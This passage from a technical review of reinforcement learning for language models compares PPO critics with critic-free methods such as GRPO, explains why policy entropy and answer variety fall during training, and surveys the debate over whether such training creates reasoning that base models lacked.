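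Shan and colleagues propose an explanation from complexity theory. An ordinary critic estimates a text's value using a fixed number of layers. Earlier work proved that transformers of fixed depth and limited numerical precision can only solve problems in TC⁰, the class of problems solvable in a constant number of parallel steps. Other work constructed decision problems whose optimal values are as hard to compute as anything in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that P is larger than TC⁰. If so, no critic of this kind can compute those values exactly, however wide its layers are, but a model allowed to write out enough intermediate steps can.

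The argument shows that hard cases exist, but not that maths solutions are among them. The theorem concerns the values of an optimal policy in constructed problems. PPO's critic instead predicts how well the current policy will do, and it only has to be approximately right. The argument also doesn't explain why the error would depend on the random seed.

The team's alternative, generative actor-critic (GenAC), uses a critic that writes an assessment of about 300 tokens and then rates the chance of success from 0 to 10. It does this about every 120 tokens of the response. The critic's prompt includes the policy's size and recent success rate. The critic first learns to imitate GPT-5's assessments, then trains by reinforcement learning with a reward of $1-(r-\hat v)^2$, where $\hat v$ is its prediction and $r$ is the actual result. The average reward is highest when the prediction equals the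 true probability of success. If the policy succeeds 60% of the time, a prediction of 0.6 earns 0.76 on average, and a prediction of 1 earns 0.60.

These critics had lower errors at every size, varied less between seeds and improved as they grew. With 8 billion parameters, the mean squared error was about 0.05, compared with 0.067 for an ordinary critic. Without the information about the policy, the error was 0.058, so that information accounts for close to half of the improvement. GPT-5 had an error of 0.129 even with this information, which suggests that a critic needs to learn about the particular policy as well as about mathematics. The new critic also keeps the language model's original output layer, so we can't be sure that extra sequential computation caused the lower error. Ranking possible next segments remained hard. The new critic picked the best of eight 33% of the time, compared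 with 20% for the ordinary critic and 12.5% for chance.

GenAC improved the trained policy only slightly. After 200 steps, it averaged 51.9% on six maths benchmarks. VC-PPO averaged 50.9% over three runs, the best of which reached 51.2%, and GRPO averaged 50.0%. Most of GenAC's lead came from two of the six benchmarks, and the researchers ran GenAC only once. They estimate that each GenAC update uses 2.1 times as much computation as a PPO update and 3.8 times as much as a GRPO update. They compared the methods after equal numbers of steps, so it is unclear whether a method that uses less computation per step would have caught up given the same total. Scoring longer segments would reduce GenAC's computation, but they calculated this saving without testing how it affects accuracy.

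### One prediction per prompt

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPPO*, train the critic to predict the chance of success $V(x)$ from the prompt alone. In their tests, an ordinary critic gave similar predictions for right and wrong solutions until the last few tokens. Their sequence-level PPO (SPPO) therefore treats the whole response as one action and gives every token in it the advantage $R-V(x)$. PPO's clip still applies to each token separately. SPPO needs only one response per prompt, because the critic predicts the average reward that GRPO estimates from a group of responses.

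On five maths benchmarks, SPPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average from 45.0% to 48.1%. GRPO with eight responses per prompt reached 47.1%, while ordinary PPO fell to 44.1% even with λ = 1. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, SPPO scored 58.1%, GRPO 57.4% and PPO 56.4%. Using a 1.5-billion-parameter critic with this larger policy worked at least as well, scoring 58.6%, and reduced peak memory by 12.8%. Wang and colleagues report that SPPO matched GRPO's best result 5.9 times faster. Much of this speedup comes from generating fewer responses, since their published settings use the same number of prompts per step for both methods and GRPO generates eight responses to each.

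SPPO doesn't assign separate credit to the parts of a response. If a solution goes wrong on its last line, SPPO also penalizes the correct lines before it. Its critic was only moderately accurate, with a correlation of 0.64 between predicted and actual success rates on 200 prompts. It predicted a success rate of about 0.5 for prompts the policy almost never solved, so each failure on those prompts got an advantage of −0.5. GRPO would give such failures an advantage of zero whenever the whole group failed. The critic's error adds noise to the update but no bias.

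### Direction and noise

Wei and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of training with and without a critic, in more than 1,200 runs, 96 of them with language models. They argue that the better choice depends on batch size (the number of responses per update) and on how heavily PPO relies on its critic. Common optimizers largely ignore the length of the gradient, so the team compared directions, using the cosine of the angle between a method's gradient and the true one. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

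Let $g$ be the true gradient and $\mu$ the average of a method's gradient estimates. The alignment $c=\cos(\mu,g)$ measures how well the method points in the right direction once noise has averaged out. The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of the estimate from one response, divided by $\|\mu\|^2$. With $B$ independent responses, the batch gradient has an average squared length of $\|\mu\|^2(1+\nu/B)$, and its average component along the true gradient is $c\|\mu\|$. Dividing the component by the length gives

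$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(\hat g_B,g)\big]\approx\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

Larger batches shrink $\nu/B$, but they can't raise the cosine above $c$. The following values of $c$ and $\nu$ are invented to show the effect:

| Method | c | ν | Cosine at B = 100 | B = 10,000 | B = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, heavy reliance on the critic | 0.90 | 500 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| PPO, light reliance on the critic | 0.98 | 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
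| GRPO | 1.00 | 2,000 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Heavy use of the critic gives the best gradient direction at the smallest batch size and the worst at the largest. GRPO overtakes heavy use at a batch size of about 5,900 and light use at about 23,000. GRPO's alignment is 1 here because subtracting the group average shortens the expected gradient without changing its direction. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can change the direction somewhat.

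Longer tasks can need larger batches. Wei and colleagues prove that if the total reward lies between 0 and 1, the variance of a simple policy gradient grows at most in proportion to the number of actions. This is an upper limit, so they also measured the noise in two simulated control tasks, Pendulum and HalfCheetah, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million attempts. As the number of actions increased from 5 to 200, GRPO's noise scale rose from 13 to 533 in Pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah, which has more joints to control. The formula closely predicted the measured cosines, with a median error of 0.015 in Pendulum and 0.003 in HalfCheetah. The critic always lowered the alignment in HalfCheetah, but it lowered the noise in only 66 of 90 comparisons, so a critic can make both worse.

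### PPO and GRPO at different batch sizes

For the language-model runs, Wei and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths problems and a 4-billion-parameter agent on terminal tasks. The agent types commands for up to 64 turns, and hidden tests check the result. PPO and GRPO used the same objective and differed in how they computed advantages. The objective drops tokens with mismatched probabilities, as IcePop does, and has no PPO clip, so the comparison tests only PPO's critic. PPO used VAPO's length-adaptive λ, where a larger α means less reliance on the critic. The table shows average test scores in per cent.

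| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Maths | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Maths | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Maths | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Maths | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
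| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO led at small batch sizes, by up to 5.9 points on the terminal tasks. At a batch size of 2,048, the three methods tested on those tasks were within 0.6 points of one another. In maths, GRPO clearly overtook only the version of PPO that relied heavily on its critic. The control tasks followed the same pattern. At 200 actions in HalfCheetah, the version of PPO that relied lightly on its critic still led at a batch size of 65,536.

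These results fit Kazemnejad's finding that critics rank next steps poorly. In the control tasks, PPO with λ = 1 scored almost the same as with α = 1.5. A critic can therefore help by predicting the final result well enough to reduce noise, even if it doesn't judge individual steps. GRPO also has to divide its responses into groups, so a small batch covers few tasks. With 16 responses per task, a batch of 128 responses covers 8 tasks, while PPO can cover 128.

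In the terminal tasks, PPO with a batch size of 128 and α = 0.5 slightly outscored GRPO with a batch size of 512, and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours against 342. The estimate leaves out about 50 GPU-hours for pretraining the critic, which all the PPO runs shared. A developer who trained only once would have to add all 50, but the total of about 141 is still less than half of what GRPO used. At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29% less computation. A critic is therefore worth keeping mainly when the budget is small or when each attempt is expensive, as it is for agents that run software or call paid services.

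The terminal results, where PPO's lead was largest, rest on one training run per setting. The reported error margins cover repeated tests of the same trained model, not differences between runs. Still, PPO led in all four comparisons at the two smaller batch sizes. The critics also received information hidden from the policy. In maths this was the correct answer and a worked solution, and in the terminal tasks it was the grading tests and the target state. For maths, Wei and colleagues repeated the α = 1.5 runs without this information at batch sizes from 16 to 4,096, and average test scores changed by at most 0.3 points. They report no such check for the terminal tasks. They also fixed the number of updates, so runs with larger batches trained on far more data. They fixed the learning rate too, and different rates might move the point where GRPO catches up.

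### Would the trade be the same with a reward model?

All the language-model experiments above used automatic checks, so none of the critics had to predict a reward model's scores. Ordinary chat replies are also much shorter than terminal sessions and take little compute to sample. By Wei's account, both properties should make it easier to replace the critic with a larger batch, but none of these experiments tested this.

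GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so it could also magnify small differences between reward-model scores. Right-or-wrong rewards largely avoid this problem. With rewards of 0 and 1 and at most 16 responses per group, the standard deviation of a mixed group is at least 0.24, which limits the magnification. Graded scores have no such minimum, so two replies that score 0.500 and 0.501 get advantages as large as two that score 0 and 1. In Pendulum with 25 actions, where the rewards were graded, some groups had hundreds of times the spread of others, and GRPO did worse when it divided by the standard deviation. Subtracting the group average without dividing avoids this problem and still needs no critic.

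## Why does the policy explore less as training goes on?

PPO learns only from responses that the policy samples, and these become more alike as training goes on. Reinforcing successful responses makes the samples less varied, and the KL penalty and PPO's clip can reduce their variety further.

### Only sampled responses can be reinforced

Suppose the policy writes the correct solution to a problem once in a million attempts on average, and training gives it eight attempts on each of 20 passes through the data. The chance of at least one success in these 160 attempts is $1-(1-10^{-6})^{160}$, or about 0.016%. A 50% chance would take almost 700,000 attempts. If every attempt fails, there is no success to reinforce. GRPO's advantages are all zero. PPO's advantages are negative if the critic predicted some reward, so the update only makes the policy less likely to repeat what it wrote.

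Learning from failures does little to help the policy find a rare solution. In a model where each response has its own parameter, lowering a wrong response's probability from 90% to 80% doubles the probability of every other response, because together they now have 20% instead of 10%. A solution with a probability of one in a million therefore rises only to two in a million.

Real networks share parameters between responses, which can help much more. If the solution takes six steps, each with a 10% chance, the policy has a one-in-a-million chance of completing it. If other problems teach the policy to take each step half the time, that chance rises to 1.6%. But *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) proves that sharing can also cause an update to lower the probability of every sampled response, including the correct ones. This happens when the responses have similar gradients and the gradients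 of the incorrect ones are sufficiently larger.

*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) points out that PPO and GRPO also give no credit for a promising approach that has not yet worked. A policy might try to solve a programming task with dynamic programming, which stores the answers to subproblems, and fail the unit tests because of a small bug. If its usual exhaustive search passes, training steers it back to that slower method before it has learned to use dynamic programming correctly.

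A training run can get stuck when the model rarely succeeds. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on a maths benchmark fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and stayed near zero. Its responses ran into the length limit and almost never gave a final answer in the required format. In most updates around the collapse, every response in a group of responses received the same reward, so the policy had nothing to learn from.

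### Success concentrates the distribution

Reinforcement can narrow the policy even when several approaches are correct. Suppose that the policy solves a problem by method X 20% of the time and by method Y 2% of the time, and gives a wrong answer in the other 78%. Both methods always earn a reward of 1, so both have an advantage of 0.78. In the simple model used earlier for mediocre responses, each response's parameter grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage:

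$$0.20\times0.78\approx0.156\;\;\text{(X)},\qquad 0.02\times0.78\approx0.016\;\;\text{(Y)}$$

X's parameter grows ten times as fast as Y's because the policy samples X ten times as often. When the policy is right 99% of the time, 98.4% of all its responses use X and 0.6% use Y. Y is then rarer than it was at the start, even though it always produced a correct answer.

The average reward doesn't penalize a policy for exploring less, since a policy with one reliable method scores as well as one with two. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that policies collapse onto a few outcomes because they maximize average reward, and that insufficient exploration or weak regularization is only part of the explanation.

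Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, analyse the same effect for single tokens. Consider an idealized update that multiplies the probability of each possible next token $a$ by $e^{\eta A(a)}$, where $A(a)$ is its advantage and $\eta$ the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. To first order, policy entropy changes by

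$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\;\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\,A(a)\big)$$

Entropy falls when likely tokens have higher advantages than unlikely ones, and rises when an unlikely token is better. Suppose the policy gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, for an entropy of 0.33. If only the likely token leads to a reward of 1, the advantages are +0.1 and −0.9, and the covariance between log-probability and advantage is 0.20. A step with $\eta=0.1$ then lowers the entropy by about 0.02. If only the unlikely token leads to the reward, the covariance is −0.20 and the entropy rises by about the same amount.

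A pretrained model's confident choices are often good ones, so the first case is more common. When Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, the covariance stayed positive throughout and was larger on easier problems. A very small fraction of tokens accounted for most of it. At the first step, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

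Cui and colleagues found that the covariance and the loss of entropy followed very similar curves. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), however, reports only weak rank correlations between the two and suggests that the theory assumes a simpler optimizer than the ones used in practice. The formula explains why entropy tends to fall, but it may not accurately predict how much it falls in any one step.

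### The trade between entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues also found that a simple curve related entropy $H$ to accuracy $R$ on test problems over a training run:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ are fitted to each model and dataset. With the invented values $a=0.15$ and $b=0.60$, the curve gives the following accuracies.

| Entropy | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
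| Accuracy | 19% | 35% | 43% | 45% |

Entropy can't fall below zero, so accuracy can't exceed $b-a$, which is 45% here. The policy also loses most of its entropy early. On average over 11 runs of 2,400 steps, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 steps.

Cui and colleagues trained the 11 base models, which came from four families and had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on maths and programming with automatic checkers. By default, they used no KL penalty. They used GRPO and three other algorithms, none of which has PPO's critic. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the fitted curve did not depend on which of three of these algorithms they used. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

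The ceiling applies only while training stays on the same curve. When Cui and colleagues limited updates on the tokens with the highest covariance, entropy levelled off more than ten times higher than without this limit. The 32-billion-parameter model then averaged 52.2% on seven maths benchmarks, compared with 45.8% for ordinary GRPO. They acknowledge that the pattern differed in other studies that used different models or data not generated by the policy, so the law may not be universal.

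A good fit doesn't show that the loss of entropy caused the plateau. Accuracy and entropy both change quickly at first and then level off, so a smooth curve could relate them even if neither affected the other. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives a law of the same form, but only by assuming that the fully trained policy earns a perfect reward and that the learning rate shrinks exponentially.

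### What the KL penalty preserves

One might expect a penalty for leaving the reference model to preserve the variety of its answers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that it often doesn't, even with perfect optimization. From the formula for the optimal policy, the ratio between two responses is

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

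If two responses are equally likely at first and their rewards differ by 0.2, then at β = 0.05 the better-scoring one ends up $e^4\approx55$ times as likely as the other, a split of about 98 to 2. Learned reward models rarely give two responses exactly the same score, so in RLHF a small and possibly meaningless difference can almost eliminate one of two good answers. GX-Chen and colleagues note that at β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, a difference of 0.1 makes the better-scoring response about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

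A strong penalty has the opposite drawback, because it can keep a better response rare. Suppose a response with a probability of 10⁻⁶ earns a reward 1 higher than the answer the policy otherwise gives. At β = 0.1 its probability rises to only about 2%, while at β = 0.05 it rises to 99.8%. The two answers are equally likely near β = 0.072. Only a narrow range of β keeps both in use, and that range differs for every pair of responses, so no single setting can preserve variety in general.

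An automatic checker gives all correct answers the same reward. When two responses have equal rewards, the exponential is 1, so β doesn't affect their ratio. Methods X and Y would stay at 10 to 1 in the optimal policy however weak the penalty was.

Training can produce a narrower policy than this optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model equally for writing 1 or 2 in the right format. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one of the two answers, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. The optimal policy would have kept the base model's ratio between the two. So unless the base model almost never wrote 2, part of the collapse must have come from the training process, which reinforces frequent successes more often.

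GX-Chen and colleagues show that penalties based on either "reverse" or "forward" KL divergence can produce a varied or a narrow optimum, depending mainly on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities. Researchers have often blamed the direction of the penalty for reduced exploration. RLHF normally uses reverse KL, which averages over the policy's responses and has a reputation for settling on one kind of answer. Forward KL averages over the reference model's responses and has a reputation for covering them all.

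*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that if the reference model gives every response some probability, the optimal policy does too and therefore can't collapse completely. However, a response with a probability of $10^{-43}$ will never appear in a sample.

The penalty's effect on exploration matters most for RLHF, since much reasoning training omits the penalty. For example, *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) leaves it out because recent studies found that it often has a negligible or harmful effect on reasoning tasks.

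### The clip holds back rare tokens

PPO's clip limits relative changes in probability, which restricts rare tokens far more than common ones. With an upper limit of 1.2, a token that has a probability of 0.01 and a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability reaches 0.012. A token at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so the upper limit never applies to it.

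The limit resets with each batch, so a rare token can still become common, but slowly. If every batch raised the token's probability exactly to the limit, it would take 22 batches to go from 0.01 to above 0.5. The policy would also have to sample the token in each of those batches, or rely on updates to other tokens to raise its probability.

The lower limit keeps rare tokens from disappearing. A token with probability 0.01 falls by the 20% that this limit allows when its logit, the raw score from which the network computes its probability, drops by only 0.23. A token with probability 0.9 needs a drop of 1.25. Both limits therefore act mostly on rare tokens, though the upper one keeps their probabilities from rising.

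Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, use a simplified model of training to show that the clip's upper limit lowers entropy and its lower limit raises it, even when rewards are random. The result depends on pretrained language models giving most of the probability to a few tokens, and it need not hold for other distributions. Park and colleagues also report controlling entropy by adjusting the two limits in training on maths problems. PPO and GRPO use the same clip, so the effect should also occur in RLHF with a critic, although its strength may differ.

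### Lost variety in RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues studied the problem in RLHF itself in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). GX-Chen and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that reinforcement learning improves quality but reduces diversity. In another example from the same year, the Fudan team's chat models settled into a few patterns under ordinary PPO.

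GX-Chen and colleagues provide more recent evidence with a learned reward model. They used GRPO and RLOO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model on real user prompts, and measured the variety of its answers to a separate set of creative questions.

| | Starting model | GRPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the training reward model | 10.94 | 14.80 | 15.56 |
| Variety of word sequences | 0.413 | 0.497 | 0.514 |
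| Variety of meaning | 0.220 | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| Average number of functionally distinct answers | 4.01 | 3.96 | 3.88 |

After training, the model varied its wording more but its meaning less, so a measure of wording alone would have suggested that training had made the model more diverse. Variety of meaning fell by a modest 12 to 13%, while the number of distinct answers fell by less than the margin of error. These results come from one small model trained without a critic, so they show that a loss of variety in meaning can occur in RLHF, but not how large it usually is under PPO.

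### Does falling entropy do harm?

Some loss of entropy is a normal part of learning. A policy that has learned the capital of Australia should put nearly all its probability on Canberra. The loss is harmful if the policy also stops sampling alternatives it would need for problems it can't yet solve.

Several results suggest that low entropy is often harmless or even useful. In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models only to become more certain, for 10 steps on a single unlabeled example. They report gains comparable to or greater than those from training with thousands of examples. Park and colleagues attribute the gains that some models make from random rewards to falling entropy. In both cases the training gave the model no information about which answers were right, so it must have drawn out abilities the model already had.

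*Not All Entropy Is Equal* compares several training methods and finds that higher entropy does not reliably lead to higher accuracy. One method drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the 7-billion-parameter model still scored 71.0% on a maths benchmark, compared with 77.2% for the best method. The best method did not have the highest pass@64, however, so the ranking also depends on whether a user takes one answer or many.

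However, Cui and colleagues improved performance by restraining updates on a few tokens, which suggests that the usual loss of entropy hurts performance. *Reasoning with Exploration* finds a positive correlation between entropy and exploratory reasoning, though this doesn't establish which causes the other.

In *PAEC*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an intervention that supports entropy only at positions where the policy has more than one likely continuation. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose from 30.3% under ordinary GRPO to 32.7%, while accuracy by majority vote over 8 to 32 responses rose from 35.5% to 41.6%. Variety should matter more for the vote, because voting can't correct a mistake that every response repeats.

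Preserving entropy everywhere works less well. Cui and colleagues found that a small entropy bonus had little effect and a large one made entropy explode. An intermediate setting kept entropy stable but did not beat their other runs. A KL penalty also stabilized entropy, but accuracy got worse. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on practical training experience, describes a run in which entropy stayed high but accuracy fluctuated.

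These results are easier to reconcile because average token entropy can miss a loss of variety in the methods a policy uses. Suppose a 1,000-token solution has one decisive token, where the policy chooses between two equally likely methods. The entropy of that choice is 0.69, which adds only 0.0007 to the average. The policy could stop using one of the methods without visibly changing the average, or keep the average high by varying its phrasing while always using the same method. Pass@k at large k, or a count of the distinct methods used, would show such a loss more directly.

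Nearly all of this evidence comes from training with automatic checkers, where a new way to earn the reward is usually another correct solution. With a learned reward model, a policy that explores more widely is also more likely to find responses that the reward model scores too highly, so the loss of variety may sometimes protect RLHF from a faulty reward.

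## Can this training produce reasoning the base model lacked?

A policy that has lost variety could still have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about whether reinforcement learning teaches this, partly because they mean different things by "new" reasoning. A language model gives every response some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would produce any solution. A solution can therefore only be new relative to a number of attempts. Some researchers count a solution as new if the base model never produced it in a few hundred tries, others if it went from very rare to common, and others if it combines steps the model could previously do only separately.

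### Early experiments with PPO

Havrilla, Du and colleagues studied this question in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), before long reasoning traces became common. They trained Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on grade-school maths problems, using PPO with a critic and a KL penalty. They compared PPO with simpler methods, including expert iteration, which samples many solutions, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes the original model on them. Some runs rewarded only a correct final answer, while others used a learned reward model that predicted correctness.

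The 7-billion-parameter model gave these results after two or four passes of supervised fine-tuning:

| | Accuracy with one attempt | Pass@96 |
|---|---|---|
| Two passes | 36% | 76% |
| Two passes, then PPO | 43% | 80% |
| Four passes | 41% | 72% |
| Four passes, then PPO | 44% | 77% |

PPO raised pass@96 by only 4 points over the lightly fine-tuned model. Most methods ended within about 3 points of the best pass@96 for their model size, and the learned reward model made little difference. PPO stopped improving after about 60,000 sampled responses. Havrilla and colleagues concluded that the models explored little beyond what pretraining and fine-tuning had taught them.

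However, the conclusion depends on the starting point. Without any prior fine-tuning, PPO raised the 13-billion-parameter model's pass@96 from 27% to 83%. It made many more problems solvable than the raw model could manage, but only brought the model to about the level reached by fine-tuning on written solutions, which scored 84%. The raw model's low score may also partly reflect difficulty with the expected format, since it had only two example solutions to follow.

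### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the comparison on a much larger scale in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which started the current debate. They compared models trained with verifiable rewards, mostly using GRPO, with their base models. They tested Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on six maths benchmarks, two models on programming, and one on maths questions about images. They sampled up to 128 or 1,024 responses per problem, depending on the benchmark.

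The trained models solved more problems with one attempt each, but the base models solved more with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Even DAPO-32B, which scored nearly 30 points higher than its base model on competition problems with one attempt, lost that advantage as the number of attempts grew.

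A simple example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model can solve 80% of problems, each with a 5% chance per attempt, while the trained model can solve only 60%, each with a 70% chance. The remaining problems are hopeless for each model. Then

$$\text{pass@}k_{\text{base}}=0.8\,(1-0.95^k),\qquad \text{pass@}k_{\text{trained}}=0.6\,(1-0.3^k)$$

| Attempts k | 1 | 8 | 28 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
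| Base model | 4% | 27% | 61% | 80% |
| Trained model | 42% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The base model outperforms the trained model once each gets 28 attempts. The trained model is still far better for a user who wants one answer, or who can't tell which of 128 answers is right.

Yue and colleagues also compared six algorithms under the same conditions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition-level problems with a correctness reward and no KL penalty, then tested it on 821 similar problems.

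| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 |
| GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 |
| GRPO, trained three times as long | 28.3 | 63.9 |

PPO more than doubled pass@1 and left pass@256 unchanged, so on these problems the base model did not overtake it within 256 attempts. On the training problems, PPO's pass@256 fell slightly, from 67.2 to 65.8. GRPO's decline came mostly with longer training, and Yue and colleagues report no PPO run of that length. The evidence that PPO narrows the range of problems a model can solve is therefore weaker than the evidence that GRPO does, but there is no sign that PPO widens it.

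Adding a small KL penalty to a GRPO run left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Sampling at a higher temperature to restore the entropy lost in training recovered only a little of the difference.

### Were the solutions already there?

Yue and colleagues argued that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, a trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had not solved.

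They also measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A low perplexity means that a text is predictable to the model. For two AIME problems, they sampled 16 responses from the base model and 16 from the trained one. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's responses was about the same as on the more predictable of its own responses.

This test covers only two problems, and it averages over tokens, which can hide a single unlikely step. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one step whose first token the base model would choose once in a million times. That token adds $\ln(10^6)/1000\approx0.014$ to the average negative log-probability, which raises the perplexity by only 1.4%. Low perplexity can therefore show that a solution is written in a familiar way without showing that the base model would ever have found the decisive step.

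For contrast, Yue and colleagues tested a model trained by distillation, which means fine-tuning on text from a stronger model. This version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, scored clearly higher than its base model at every k they tested. Distillation avoids the exploration problem because the teacher supplies solutions that the student might never sample. The comparison shows that the student lacked these ways of reasoning before distillation. But because DeepSeek trained R1 with reinforcement learning, it doesn't show whether R1 acquired them in pretraining or afterwards.

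Yue and colleagues think that pretraining both makes reinforcement learning possible and limits it. There are too many possible texts to search at random, so the policy depends on what it learned in pretraining to produce anything that earns a reward. Responses that depart from what it learned are usually nonsense, and training then makes such departures less likely.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

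Pass@k in maths usually checks only the final answer, which a model can get right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time.

Wen, Liu and colleagues therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). This metric counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. They applied it to DAPO-Qwen-32B and its base model with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each chain of thought several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand.

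The base model again caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k, but on the stricter measure the trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, and the training brought no improvement on Minerva. A solution counts as "new" here if it is valid and the base model fails to produce it in as many as 1,024 attempts.

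Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose 10% of responses reason correctly, and correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time, compared with 20% for flawed reasoning. The average reward is 0.27. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average advantage is therefore 0.63 for correct reasoning and −0.07 for flawed reasoning. Training thus favours correct reasoning even though the checker scores only the answer. The calculation assumes the policy already samples some correct reasoning, so it explains how valid solutions become common but not how the policy could begin to produce one it lacked.

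The improvement was slow in the researchers' own training run. After 180 steps, the policy answered most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of those correct answers still came from flawed reasoning.

Lucky guesses probably can't explain the whole crossover. Yue and colleagues had read the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems it solved. They found at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25 grade-school problems and for 5 of the 6 clear cases in a filtered set of AIME problems. The crossover also appeared in programming, where passing a full set of unit tests by luck is very unlikely. CoT-Pass@K also depends on its judge, which would create the same kind of gap if it rejected the base model's sketchier solutions too readily.

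### Longer training and a stricter test

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that most experiments end too early. As Wen and colleagues summarize it, earlier runs may have trained on a single domain, such as maths, and stopped before real exploration began. *ProRL* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and reports new reasoning patterns, but also acknowledges some loss in pass@k. It also counts problems as "new" if they become solvable within the same number of attempts.

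Separate error bars at each value of k can't establish that two pass@k curves cross, because estimates at neighbouring values reuse the same responses. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, compared trained and base models on the same problems and required significant evidence both that the trained model led at small k and that it trailed at large k. Of nine public models tested at the usual limits on response length, including four from Yue's study, only one narrowly met this standard, and none did after a correction for testing several models at once.

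The limit on response length turned out to matter a great deal, because a response that reaches it without an answer counts as wrong. Yang tested DeepScaleR, a model trained with verifiable rewards, and its base model on the same 1,000 problems at three limits:

| Token limit | Base responses cut off | Trained responses cut off | Do the curves cross? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | No |
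| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | Apparently, but without enough evidence |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | Yes |

The shorter limits held back the base model and hid a real crossover. In other comparisons, they could create one.

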